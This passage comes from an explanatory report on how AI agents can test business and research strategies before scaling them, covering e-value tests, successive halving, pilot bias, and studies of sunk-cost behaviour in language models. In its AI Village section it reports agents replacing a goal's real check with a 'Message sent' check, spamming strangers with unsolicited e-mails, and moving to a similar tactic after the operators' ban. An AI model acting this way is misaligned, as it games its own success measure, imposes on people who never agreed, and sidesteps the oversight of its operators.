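where *κ* (kappa) is a constant between 0 and 1. The published example fits *κ* = 1/2, which gives *e* = 1/(2√*p*). POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* (alpha) is the highest acceptable rate of false acceptance. For a limit of 10%, the product has to reach 10. If it doesn't get there within the allowed number of tests, the hypothesis remains unvalidated.

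In the example, POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signaling protein. The first test found nothing, with a *p*-value of 1, so the product of the e-values fell from its starting value of 1 to 0.5. The second had a *p*-value of 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.33, which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth had a *p*-value of 0.00047 and an e-value of about 23. The paper reports a final product of 30.78, which is correct only if the third test counts as another 0.5. If POPPER skipped that test, the product would be about 61. Both figures are well above 10.

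The method works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets all their money in each round on there being a real effect. If there is no effect, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler's money can't grow on average, whenever they stop, and the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten. The agent has to count unsuccessful tests, which shrink the total, because this limit no longer holds if it leaves them out.

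The guarantee also requires every test to be relevant and every *p*-value to be valid, and language models do not always meet these conditions. Huang and colleagues shuffled data to create cases with no real effect and found that POPPER wrongly accepted the hypothesis in 8% to 10% of them, depending on the dataset. It validated 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. When they removed the relevance check, the rate of false acceptances rose to 30% or more on the two genetics datasets. With the weaker model Claude Haiku 3.5, the rate reached 78% on one of them. In a small comparison, nine biologists and bioinformaticians given the same kind of task had error rates similar to POPPER's and took almost ten times as long.

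POPPER tries to refute the claim that there is no effect, not the hypothesis itself. It can therefore fail to validate a true hypothesis because the tests were weak, and it missed more than a third of the true hypotheses. An agent using this approach would scale up a strategy only after finding enough evidence that it works. That is sensible when a bad campaign would be ruinous, but it is a drawback when the agent gives up many good ones.

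The dentist agent can use the same idea to check its pilot as often as it likes. Because each dentist either buys or doesn't, it can skip *p*-values and compare the two possible rates directly. A sale is five times as likely at a 5% rate as at a 1% rate, so each sale multiplies the evidence by 5. A dentist who doesn't buy multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After *n* dentists and *k* sales, the evidence for the higher rate is

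5<sup>*k*</sup> × (0.95/0.99)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

Three sales among the first 50 dentists give a likelihood ratio of 18 in favor of a 5% sales rate over a 1% rate, so with a threshold of 10 the agent could stop there and run the campaign. If none of the first 56 dentists buys, the ratio falls just below 0.1 and the agent could drop the campaign. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test. With these thresholds, a product with a 1% rate has at most a 10% chance of ever passing, and one with a 5% rate has at most a 10% chance of being dropped.

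This can save the agent a lot of e-mails, but the fixed pilot of 200 lets fewer bad products through, passing only 2% of those with a 1% rate. The agent also has to wait before counting a dentist as someone who didn't buy. If it sends all 200 e-mails on the first morning, stopping early won't save any.

### Pilots that reach real people

These calculations include only the resources the agent itself uses. A pilot with 200 e-mails also takes the time of 200 people who did not agree to take part, and the agent can't get their attention or goodwill back.

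The AI Village, where a group of agents pursue shared goals using their own computers and e-mail accounts, shows what can happen when an agent ignores this. On December 22, 2025, the operators asked the agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could, and to count an act only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) recounts that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you e-mails, mostly to software developers and educators. AI Digest warns that this account, which a language model wrote, may contain errors.

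The goal included a good test, but the agents replaced it with an easier one. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 thanked Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. The agent recorded the act as complete after checking that a "Message sent" notice had appeared and that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. Pike was furious. Like the dentist agent's unit tests, these checks confirmed that the agent had carried out its plan, but not that anyone wanted the result.

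Two agents sent 35 e-mails between them on the first day. Those e-mails would have been a large enough pilot to raise serious doubts about the strategy if the agents had waited and counted confirmations. According to AI Digest, they received mostly silence and took it as a good sign. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts and one clearly positive reply. They stopped only after two well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained and the operators banned unsolicited e-mails.

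The operators had also missed an earlier warning. Over two weeks, agents in the same project had sent about 300 e-mails to charities and game journalists. Most contained errors or made-up claims, though many went to addresses that did not exist. Willison quotes Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, as saying that they probably should have changed the instructions then. Willison himself thinks agents should never contact strangers without human review.

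A pilot is reversible if the agent can return everyone involved to roughly where they started. A pre-order page can meet this standard if the agent can refund every customer in full and states on the page that the software doesn't exist yet. An e-mail can't fully meet the standard, because the agent can't unsend it. The agent can still limit the harm by contacting few people, being honest about who is writing and why, making it easy to refuse further messages, and promising only what it can deliver.

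A pilot is authorized if someone entitled to make the decision has approved this particular action. A general instruction to sell software is too vague. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes an approval step the project later added. Before an agent contacts someone who has not written first, it must submit the recipient and the message to the operators, who approve it only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. They added this step because agents often overestimated that value or did not consider it. An agent's own judgment that dentists will welcome its offer is therefore not enough.

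The approval should cover the number of people and the kind of effect, as well as the channel. After the operators banned unsolicited e-mails, the agents began preparing contributions to strangers' software projects, which would have taken up time from the same kind of people. The operators banned those too, 37 minutes after the first ban. Likewise, an agent with permission to e-mail 200 dentists needs new permission to e-mail 5,000, even if the pilot passes.

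Contacting only dentists who have asked to hear about the software would avoid most of these problems, but it would make the test easier to pass. If these dentists are three times as likely to buy as others, a product with a true rate of 1% would sell to 3% of them and pass the six-sale test 56% of the time instead of 2%. The agent would then need a higher pass mark, or approval to also contact a few ordinary dentists.

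## Reading a pilot and committing more in stages

After a pilot, an agent has to decide how far to trust the result and what resources to commit next. It can increase that amount in steps and drop strategies as evidence comes in, which also lets it compare several strategies without running a full trial of each.

### Successive halving

Successive halving is the simplest method of this kind. The agent tests every candidate on a small budget, drops the worse half, gives each remaining candidate twice as much new budget as in the previous round, and repeats until one is left. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied the method to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training a model.

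Suppose an agent has eight strategies and 2,400 units of budget for comparing them. Going from eight to one takes three rounds, so each round gets 800 units.

| Round | Strategies left | New units for each | Total units for each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 700 |

An equal split would give each strategy 300 units. Halving gives the last two 700 each, so it can separate close rivals that an equal split can't. Suppose the agent needs 400 units on each of the best two strategies to tell them apart, but only 50 to see that the best one beats any of the other six. The best strategy is then at worst second after 100 units and again after 300, so it survives both cuts. By 700 units, the agent can tell which of the last two is better. With an equal split, the agent stops at 300 and may choose the runner-up.

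Jamieson and Talwalkar prove a general version of this. Number the *n* strategies from best to worst, and let *t<sub>i</sub>* be the units that strategy *i* and the best one each need before their readings are sure to be in the right order. An equal split is certain to find the best strategy if the budget exceeds *n* times the largest *t<sub>i</sub>*. Halving is certain to find it if the budget exceeds

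2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ × max *i*(1 + *t<sub>i</sub>*)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and the maximum runs over every strategy except the best. If only the runner-up is hard to tell from the best strategy, halving needs about 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times the runner-up's *t<sub>i</sub>*, while an equal split needs *n* times. With 100 strategies, that is 28 times for halving and 100 for an equal split. With only eight, it is 12 times for halving and 8 for an equal split, so the guarantee favors halving only when there are many strategies. The bound for halving is cautious, though, since it asks for 4,812 units in the example, where 2,400 are enough. In their experiments, halving typically matched the accuracy of standard methods about ten times faster.

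A strategy that starts slowly can have a very large *t<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose one of the eight relies on referrals from satisfied customers. It brings in one sale per 100 units at the first reading, six at 300 units and nine at 700. A discount strategy brings in five throughout. If at least four strategies beat one sale at the first reading, halving drops the referral strategy after 100 units, before its sales rise. An equal split would have run it to 300 units, where its six sales would have ranked it above the discount strategy. Claude Fable 5's best company in CEO-Bench also started slowly, losing over a third of its cash before it grew.

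Halving therefore depends on early rankings matching later ones, as *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) points out. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of how machine-learning methods improve with more data, supports this. Halving almost always picked the best or second-best method among those whose learning curves rarely crossed, but it did so less often among those whose curves crossed frequently.

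An agent could try to predict which slow starters will catch up. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that predict clicks on advertisements. The predictions were fairly good, but the predictor first needed some complete training runs to learn from. Using the same computing power to keep more candidates to the end gave better results. When halving without predictions started with 256 candidates and kept at least 32 to the end, it never lost the best one in 100 trials. An agent that suspects a strategy is a slow starter could likewise keep it for the next round, whatever its first result.

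The agent must also choose how many strategies to start with. A larger set is more likely to include the best strategy, but it makes each trial shorter. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids this choice by running halving several times with different numbers of starters. With 2,400 units, an agent could spend 800 on halving from eight strategies, 800 on halving from four, and 800 on a direct comparison of two. This wastes some budget on the less suitable runs, but it protects against a bad guess about how much testing it takes to tell good strategies from bad ones. On a range of tuning problems, Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular methods that use past results to choose which settings to try next.

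### Why the best pilot result is too high

The strategy with the best pilot result is probably worse than that result suggests. Each result depends on both the strategy's quality and luck, so picking the highest one favors lucky strategies. If eight strategies are equally good and the errors in their results follow a normal distribution, the highest result is on average 1.42 standard deviations too high. The figure is 0.56 for two strategies and 1.77 for sixteen.

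Suppose the agent offers its $100 software to eight professions, e-mailing 200 people in each, and the true purchase rate is 3% in every profession. Each pilot would sell six copies on average, but the best of the eight would average 9.6, which suggests a purchase rate of 4.8%. A full campaign would earn about $14,000 at that rate, but only $5,000 at the true rate. Running several pilots also makes it more likely that a weak profession reaches the pass mark by chance. A profession with a 1% purchase rate passes the six-sale test only about 2% of the time, but if all eight professions have that rate, at least one passes about 12% of the time.

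The simplest correction is to test the winner again and ignore the first result when estimating its sales. Another 200 e-mails to the winning profession would sell six copies on average, because the new sample played no part in the agent's choice. Halving already does part of this if the agent compares the finalists only on results from new spending. In the example with 2,400 units, a reading from 400 new units has half the random error of a first-round reading. If the two finalists are equally good, the higher of their new readings overstates the true value by only 0.28 of a first-round standard deviation on average.

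If a second test is too expensive, the agent can pull each reading towards the average, and should pull it further when the noise is large compared with the variation in true rates. Suppose rates across professions average 3% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The noise in a pilot of 200 e-mails is about 1.2 points, so the agent should keep 1/(1 + 1.2²), or about 41%, of the difference between a reading and the average. A reading of 4.8% becomes an estimate of 3.7%. This requires a reasonable idea of how much professions differ, which the agent may not have before its first campaign.

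### Explore or Confirm: repeating tests and trying new options

Every repeated test uses budget that could have gone to a new option. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) measured how language models choose between repeating a test and trying something new. It simulates a laboratory search for a good protein variant, in which each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20. Only the best 7% of the 160,000 possible candidates work at all. The agent has 15 rounds of four measurements each. About 15% of measurements fail, and the rest return the candidate's true value with random error of about 7%. At the end, the agent names one candidate and receives that candidate's true value as its score.

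Five models were tested on an artificial landscape called the grid and on data from two real proteins, GB1 and PhoQ, with the letters scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. For comparison, a simple guessing rule tried small changes to its best candidate and retested that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The best possible score was 8.76 on all three.

| Agent | Repeat tests on the grid | Final score on the grid | Repeat tests on GB1 | Final score on GB1 |
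|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the grid, scripted rules did well when 24% to 38% of their tests were repeats. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 repeated far too many tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro too few, and GPT-6.1 Sol slightly more than the scripts. All five models scored below the guessing rule, though the comparison slightly favors the rule because Karim and Keon chose its number of repeats after seeing which worked best on each landscape. On GB1, repeats were hardly worth making, because the top candidates differed by much more than the noise. Using the same fixed share of repeat tests in every market would therefore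 be a poor rule.

The three models that repeated too much did not seem to be guarding against noise, since they still used half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats when every reading was exact. Giving them a running summary of their readings, or a description of how the landscape worked, changed their share of repeats by at most five percentage points, but a list of ten promising untried candidates reduced it sharply. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. With the list, their final scores rose by more than three points. They had apparently run out of new candidates to try, so telling them to test less would probably have helped little.

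Gemini 3.1 Pro generated many ideas but chose candidates based on lucky readings. In 78% of its grid campaigns, it had measured its final choice only once. It lost 0.38 points by choosing a worse candidate than the best it had measured, compared with 0.23 for the guessing rule. When Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns and used the last round to retest its top three candidates, they recovered only about 23% of the loss. By that round, it had dozens of candidates with a single reading each, and four more measurements were too few to tell which was best. Repeating a few tests in every round might work better, but they did not test that on the model.

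Each agent saw its full history but had no tools or notes, so an agent with a better harness might divide its budget differently. Most businesses also get fewer than sixty cheap measurements.

### Why a sound pilot can fail at full scale

A second test makes it less likely that a result was luck, but the full campaign may still differ from the pilot. The economist John List studies why social programs that work in trials disappoint when governments expand them. In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), he calls this a "voltage drop" and gives five causes: the original result was a fluke, the people in the trial were unusual, the circumstances were unusual, the expanded program had side effects that a small one lacks, or the expanded program cost more per person.

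Hunt Allcott measured the effect of starting with unusual people in "Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation" (2015). Opower mailed households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbors', and tested the reports in 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million households. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, because utilities in environmentally minded areas had joined early and utilities had begun with the households that used the most energy. Each early trial gave a valid estimate for the households in it. A dentist agent that starts with the likeliest buyers would similarly overestimate how well its strategy would work on the rest.

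Circumstances changed in Kenya, where Tessa Bold and colleagues (2018) studied a program that hired extra teachers on short contracts. Test scores rose where a charity ran the program, but not where the government offered identical contracts. Costs can also rise because a large program uses up the best supplies. In 1996, California began paying schools to shrink classes, after an experiment in Tennessee found that small classes help. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin (2009) found that smaller classes raised achievement in California, but that rushing to hire inexperienced teachers cancelled part of the gain. An agent that needs human staff to answer customers could have the same problem.

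Side effects on other people are the hardest to see in a pilot. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young job seekers in different French towns who received help finding work. Those who received help found stable jobs more often, but partly at the expense of those who didn't. Ten similar products can compete for the same customers, as they do in E-Commerce Bench. A rival may ignore 200 e-mails but cut its price after 5,000, so a pilot can be too small to provoke the reaction that matters most.

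### Small training runs as pilots

Training a large language model is so expensive that AI developers compare methods on small models and use the winner for the large one. *DataDecide* (2025) tested this approach on 25 collections of training text, using models with different numbers of parameters, the values that training adjusts. When two collections were compared at 150 million parameters, the better one was also better at 1 billion about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated from trends were no more accurate for the same computing power.

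Some of the errors come from how developers run the small tests. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 training datasets using small models, then compared the ranking with one from larger models. Developers usually train every small model with the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. But the best rate differs between datasets, and developers tune it before a large run. With standard learning rates, the correlation between the small and large rankings was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. With much lower rates, which made the comparison less sensitive to this setting, it rose above 0.92. An agent makes a similar mistake if it tests how accountants respond using an e-mail written for dentists, because it would write a better e-mail for accountants before a full campaign.

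Other differences come from scale itself. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) compared optimizers, the methods that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best new optimizers reached the same result 1.4 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW, in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A developer who relied on the result from the smaller models would have overestimated the speedup at the larger size.

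Rankings can also reverse with scale. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared models trained first on general text and then on mathematics. After a small amount of general text, models trained with the optimizer Muon learned the mathematics with less damage to their earlier abilities than models trained with AdamW. With more general text, AdamW did better, and larger models needed less text to reach this reversal. A better test at a single small size would have made developers more confident in the optimizer that did worse at larger scale.

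More careful pilots help. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the performance of one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable trend. With 256, the prediction was accurate. Part of the poor reputation of small runs therefore comes from poor tuning.

Predicting much further ahead was unreliable even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs for a language model, "pre-norm" and "post-norm", which differ in where the model rescales its internal signals. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. Far beyond those sizes, the predicted winner depended on an assumption about the lowest error each design could reach, which small runs can barely measure. They chose pre-norm, the standard choice today. Since they knew that answer in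 advance, their choice is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about an open question.

Low error also does not guarantee that a model will do well on a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that performance on specific tasks more often than not followed no predictable trend with scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small models alone can't show whether their results predict those of large models, so researchers have to check with some larger runs.

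For a business agent, the equivalent is a medium-sized stage between the pilot and the full campaign. The agent should judge that stage only by the new customers it reaches. Suppose the agent e-mails the most promising dentists first and sells 10 copies to the first 200, then 12 to the next 800. At $2 an e-mail and $100 a copy, it needs 2% of dentists to buy to break even. Its overall rate is 2.2%, so the campaign is still $200 ahead. But only 1.5% of the last 800 dentists bought, and at that rate the remaining 4,000 e-mails would lose $2,000.

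Even 800 e-mails leave some doubt, since a group with a true rate of 2% would buy 12 copies or fewer about one time in five. The agent could send another 800 before deciding, at an expected loss of about $400 if the true rate is 1.5%. That would be worthwhile only if the agent thinks the rate has a fair chance of being higher.

### Deciding to stop

The money already spent should not affect the decision to stop. Suppose the first 3,000 e-mails cost $6,000 and brought in $4,500. The agent then finds that its order page did not work on phones, repairs it, and expects 2.5% of the remaining 2,000 dentists to buy. E-mailing them would cost $4,000 and bring in $5,000, so the agent should continue. The whole campaign would then lose $500, compared with $1,500 if it stopped. If it expected only 1.5% to buy, the remaining e-mails would bring in $3,000, less than they cost, and it should stop.

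People often continue a plan because of what they have already spent on it, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. Psychologists call putting more into a failing plan escalation of commitment. Two studies seem to disagree about whether language models do this.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, August 2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test from 1976. The model plays an executive who funds one of two company divisions, learns how it performed, and then divides another $20 million between them. On average, it gave a failing division $4.65 million when it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. People in the original experiment instead gave the most to failing divisions they had chosen themselves.

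The result changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 46.2% of trials when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when the two were equals. They also report that the average share of money going to one division was 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, but 0.487 overall. These averages are inconsistent, because two groups of almost equal size would average about 0.73. The escalation counts may still be correct, but somebody should check them against the original data before relying on them.

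In the last experiment by Barkett and colleagues, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years. His stock options depended on the division, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a new $50 million. The experiment had no comparison group without the earlier commitment, so it does not show that this commitment caused the choice. His stock options alone would give him a selfish reason to favor the division, even if he had never supported it before.

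*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, September 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B in any of 12 conditions. Bose asked the model whether to continue a project, with and without a sentence about money already spent. The conditions varied whether the prompt named the psychological effect, whether it used a textbook story or an invented one, and whether it gave the model an agreeable personality, a skeptical one or neither. Mentioning the money changed the share of answers in favor of continuing by less than two percentage points in every condition, compared with about 35 points in people. But the prompts also included statements that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. Those statements left no reason to continue, with or without the sentence about money, so the test could easily have missed a moderate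 bias.

An agent on a long task usually has to work out for itself that its strategy is failing. Xiao and Yu (2026) tested a situation closer to this in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. Their agents answered questions by searching a small collection of invented documents. Some agents started with a history of ten steps along a path that could not lead to the answer, and others with an equally long history of irrelevant searches. Compared with the irrelevant history, the dead-end history made eight of the nine models less likely to switch to a productive search, by 3.6 to 63.5 percentage points. The largest drop was in Qwen3-Next, which switched in 87% of trials after the irrelevant history and 23.5% after the dead-end one. The ninth model, MiniMax M2.5, showed no effect.

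Xiao and Yu detected no difference between agents told that the earlier work was their own and agents told that it was someone else's. That is hard to explain as reluctance to admit a mistake. A simpler explanation is that a history full of one kind of search makes another search of that kind more likely. The prompt also told agents with the dead-end history to continue from where they had left off, which may have encouraged them to keep searching the same way.

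| Experiment | Model | How the earlier commitment appeared | What the model knew about prospects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkett and colleagues, one investor | o4-mini | Its own or a predecessor's investment | Past performance | No escalation |
| Barkett and colleagues, two equals | o4-mini | Its own investment, then a discussion | Past performance | Escalation in 99.2% of trials |
| Barkett and colleagues, loyal executive | o4-mini | 20 years of support, plus stock options | Long decline, while a rival division gained | 68.95% of money to the failing division |
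| Bose | gpt-oss-120B | One sentence about past spending | A statement that stopping was better | No effect |
| Xiao and Yu | Nine models | Ten steps of past work | Only what the searches suggested | Less switching in eight models |

The two studies agree where their tasks are most alike. Neither found that past spending led a single model without a loyal role to favor a failing project. The disagreement concerns situations that Bose did not test. Settling it would require running the same models on one task and varying four features separately: whether there was any past investment, whether the prompt states the prospects or leaves the model to infer them, whether the role has a personal stake, and whether one copy decides or two discuss it. If the loyal executive still favored the division without any past investment, the cause would be the role. If past spending mattered only when the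 prospects were unclear, Bose's result could be correct and real agents could still show an effect.

As an easy precaution until that experiment is run, an agent's builder could have a fresh copy of the model decide before each new stage whether to continue. The copy would read the results and the stopping rule, but not the long history of work on the strategy. None of these studies tested this, but Xiao and Yu's results suggest leaving out the history.

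## Building the test into the agent's procedure

A builder can make an agent test its strategy without retraining the model. The simplest way is to put an instruction in the prompt, such as "run a pilot before spending more than a tenth of the budget", but agents do not reliably follow these instructions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open research problems and told them which files and records to hand in, such as a dated plan written before they ran the evaluation. In 128 of the 135 submissions, some of these were missing or inadequate.

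The harness can instead enforce the requirement by blocking a resource-intensive action until the agent has a test result. Most published designs of this kind are for agents that do machine-learning research. These agents' strategies are ideas for improving a model, and scaling up usually means a full training run.

### A pilot only when past results are not enough

Experimental Experience Modeling (EEM), which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in September in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, adds a decision between having an idea and running the full experiment. Suppose an agent is training an image classifier and wonders whether to add distorted copies of its training images. Under EEM, it would go through five steps:

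1. It retrieves records of its earlier experiments that bear on the idea. One shows that distorted copies helped a small model.
2. It judges whether these records are enough to make the decision. If they are, it skips to step 5.
3. If they are not, it names the gap. Here, it doesn't know whether the copies also help the larger model it now uses.
4. It designs a pilot to fill only that gap, and runs it for at most 120 seconds.
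5. It decides whether to proceed to the full experiment, revise the idea or reject it.

After each pilot or full experiment, the model writes a lesson and stores it with the original record. The lesson gives the conditions under which the result holds, what the experiment found, and what this implies for later decisions. The library of lessons starts empty for every research topic, so the agent can't use anything it learned on a previous one.

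Step 2 keeps EEM from running pilots on questions the agent has already answered. It is also a weak point, because the same model makes the judgments in steps 2 and 5. An overconfident model could accept thin evidence and never run a pilot.

Wei and colleagues tested EEM on ARC-Bench, a set of 25 machine-learning research topics. Every system used GPT-5.3-Codex. A language model graded the work, and the analysis of results counted for half the overall score.

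| System | Writing code | Running experiments | Analyzing results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEM | 0.911 | 0.619 | 0.582 | 0.674 |
| AutoResearchClaw, the best rival | 0.938 | 0.562 | 0.442 | 0.596 |
| EEM with records but no lessons | 0.874 | 0.598 | 0.563 | 0.649 |
| EEM without pilots | 0.798 | 0.454 | 0.504 | 0.565 |
| EEM without past results | 0.671 | 0.413 | 0.470 | 0.506 |

EEM also used 11.4% fewer tokens than AutoResearchClaw, even with the extra steps. This figure excludes the experiments' computing time.

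Without pilots, EEM scored lower than its best rival, so the pilots seem to matter a great deal. But its score for running experiments also fell, from 0.619 to 0.454, so part of the benefit may come from finding broken code early, which a 120-second run does well, rather than from finding bad ideas. EEM was also designed around pilots, so removing them may hurt it more than adding them would help another system.

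Past results mattered even more than pilots, which fits the way agents in E-Commerce Bench wasted what they had learned about prices.

The evidence comes from one benchmark, and a model that grades written analysis might favor EEM's orderly records. Wei and colleagues repeated the whole process on only one topic, where four runs scored between about 0.68 and 0.77, a range about as wide as EEM's lead over AutoResearchClaw. Averaging over 25 topics should remove most of this noise if scores on the other topics vary no more between runs.

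### Choosing among many ideas

EEM assesses whether an idea deserves a full experiment, but an agent can often think of far more ideas than it can test. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes 15 versions of its next experiment, and a model compares them in a knockout tournament. Only the winner gets a full run. In one variant, the model only reads the plans, the code and the scores of earlier experiments. In the other, it first runs pilots with a five-minute limit.

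Foster and colleagues gave each agent 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of 20 tasks. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, agents that picked a version at random scored 0.684. Reading raised this to 0.711 and pilots to 0.729. Running all 15 versions in full and keeping the best would have scored 0.748, ignoring the extra time this takes. The pilots therefore achieved about 70% of the possible gain over random choice, and reading alone about 40%.

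The advantage of pilots over reading alone is uncertain, however. With either method, a randomly chosen run beat a run with random picks about 59% of the time, which is not far outside what chance could produce. Pilots also slowed the agent slightly early on. With pilots, it took 15.5 hours to reach the score that random picks reached in 24, compared with 14.9 hours with reading alone.

A separate test on pairs of past experiments gives clearer support for pilots. Models that only read the two candidates picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time. With pilots, accuracy was 78.5% after five minutes, 82.8% after 30 minutes and 84.0% after four hours, so most of the gain came in the first five minutes.

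The reliability of a pilot also depended on how the model shortened the experiment. Pilots on the full dataset were more reliable than pilots on a sample. Accuracy fell when the model removed data augmentation (altered copies of the training data) or the schedule that changes the learning rate during training, because the candidates often depended on them. A pilot can be much smaller than the full run, but it has to keep whatever is supposed to make the idea work.

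This design ranks the 15 versions and always picks one, even if all of them are bad. A builder would have to add a minimum score to make it a falsification check.

PrimeScientist (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula, rather than a model's judgment, to choose among research plans. One model writes and revises the plans, which the system stores as branches of a tree, and another carries them out. The system picks branches at random, each with probability proportional to *Q*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *Q* is the branch's average score. The exponent *α* is 1 divided by the share of the budget that remains, up to a maximum of 10.

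Suppose two branches have scores of 0.6 and 0.5. With the whole budget left, *α* is 1 and the system picks the higher-scoring branch 55% of the time. This rises to 59% with half the budget left and 86% with a tenth left. The system therefore explores more at the start, when it still has enough budget to use what it learns.

On 12 AI research tasks, PrimeScientist scored 0.774 on average with 13.3 attempts per task. AutoResearch, which keeps improving a single line of work, scored 0.702 with 27 attempts and the same token budget. Another comparison, on eight tasks, varied only the selection rule. PrimeScientist's rule scored 0.598, always choosing the best branch scored 0.563, and choosing at random scored 0.546. These differences are small and come from single runs, so they could easily be noise.

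Each attempt is also a complete experiment, so PrimeScientist spreads full trials more sensibly without reducing the resources each one takes. On the research tasks, the score that guided its search came from comparing the agent's conclusions with already published findings. An agent working on an open question, or selling to dentists, would have no known answers to compare against.

### Getting an agent out of its first idea

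An agent can run hundreds of tests and still test only one kind of idea. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming task. Final scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the weaker runs did not catch up when given much more computing power. When a language model compared the programs by approach, those from the same run tended to form clusters, which Cai and colleagues call "idea basins".

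As a remedy, the harness forks the agent into four copies after 33% and 66% of the budget. Each copy keeps the files but none of the earlier conversation, and works for about 6% of the budget. The harness then continues with the copy that scores highest. The run also begins with four copies, working from scratch.

Across 13 tasks, with each task's scores rescaled from 0 to 1, this method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs. On the 11 tasks that were cheaper to run, flushing alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, forking alone to 0.57, and both together to 0.71.

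The result for flushing supports leaving out the history when a fresh copy of a model reviews a strategy, as Xiao and Yu's experiment suggested. The harness already summarized the history regularly in the ordinary runs, but they still got stuck.

A fresh start doesn't guarantee a new idea either. In a puzzle about packing shapes, three of the four fresh copies stayed with the old approach. The fourth made a change 43 times the size of a typical step and finished with 93.9 points, against a median of 84.6 for single runs. A builder who started only one fresh copy could easily have missed that change.

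The method spends about 72% of the budget on three rounds of four copies, and the harness throws away three quarters of that work, or 54% of the total. This was worthwhile because a program could score every attempt quickly and reliably. A dentist agent that forked into four sales strategies would need four groups of customers and would have to wait for each group to decide. Like successive halving, the method can also drop a strategy that starts slowly.

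The harness itself can cause the narrow search. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed one agent through about 100 experiments over ten weeks. Its instructions were to keep a change only if it improved the best score. The agent came to prefer small, safe changes. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this mostly to the rule, because a bold idea often needs several changes before it works. They suggest setting aside part of the budget for bold ideas, but have not tested this.

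### Who judges the result

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka et al., 2026) tests a method called HExA, in which the model chooses its own experiments but a simulator determines whether they succeed. The tests use physics puzzles, such as dropping a ball onto a catapult so that another ball lands on a target. After each batch of puzzles, a second model turns the attempts into short skills and warnings for the first to read. For example, if a small change in drop height moves the landing point a long way, the agent should try the midpoint instead of continuing in small steps.

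On new catapult puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 11% of the time when it could experiment but kept no lessons, and 83% of the time with HExA. Chandra and colleagues then kept the skills the same and varied how much feedback the model got from the simulator. On average across the catapult and another hard puzzle, it solved 19% without feedback, or 45% if it reasoned for longer. When the simulator reported only whether each attempt had worked, the model solved 90%, almost the same as the 91% it solved with full feedback.

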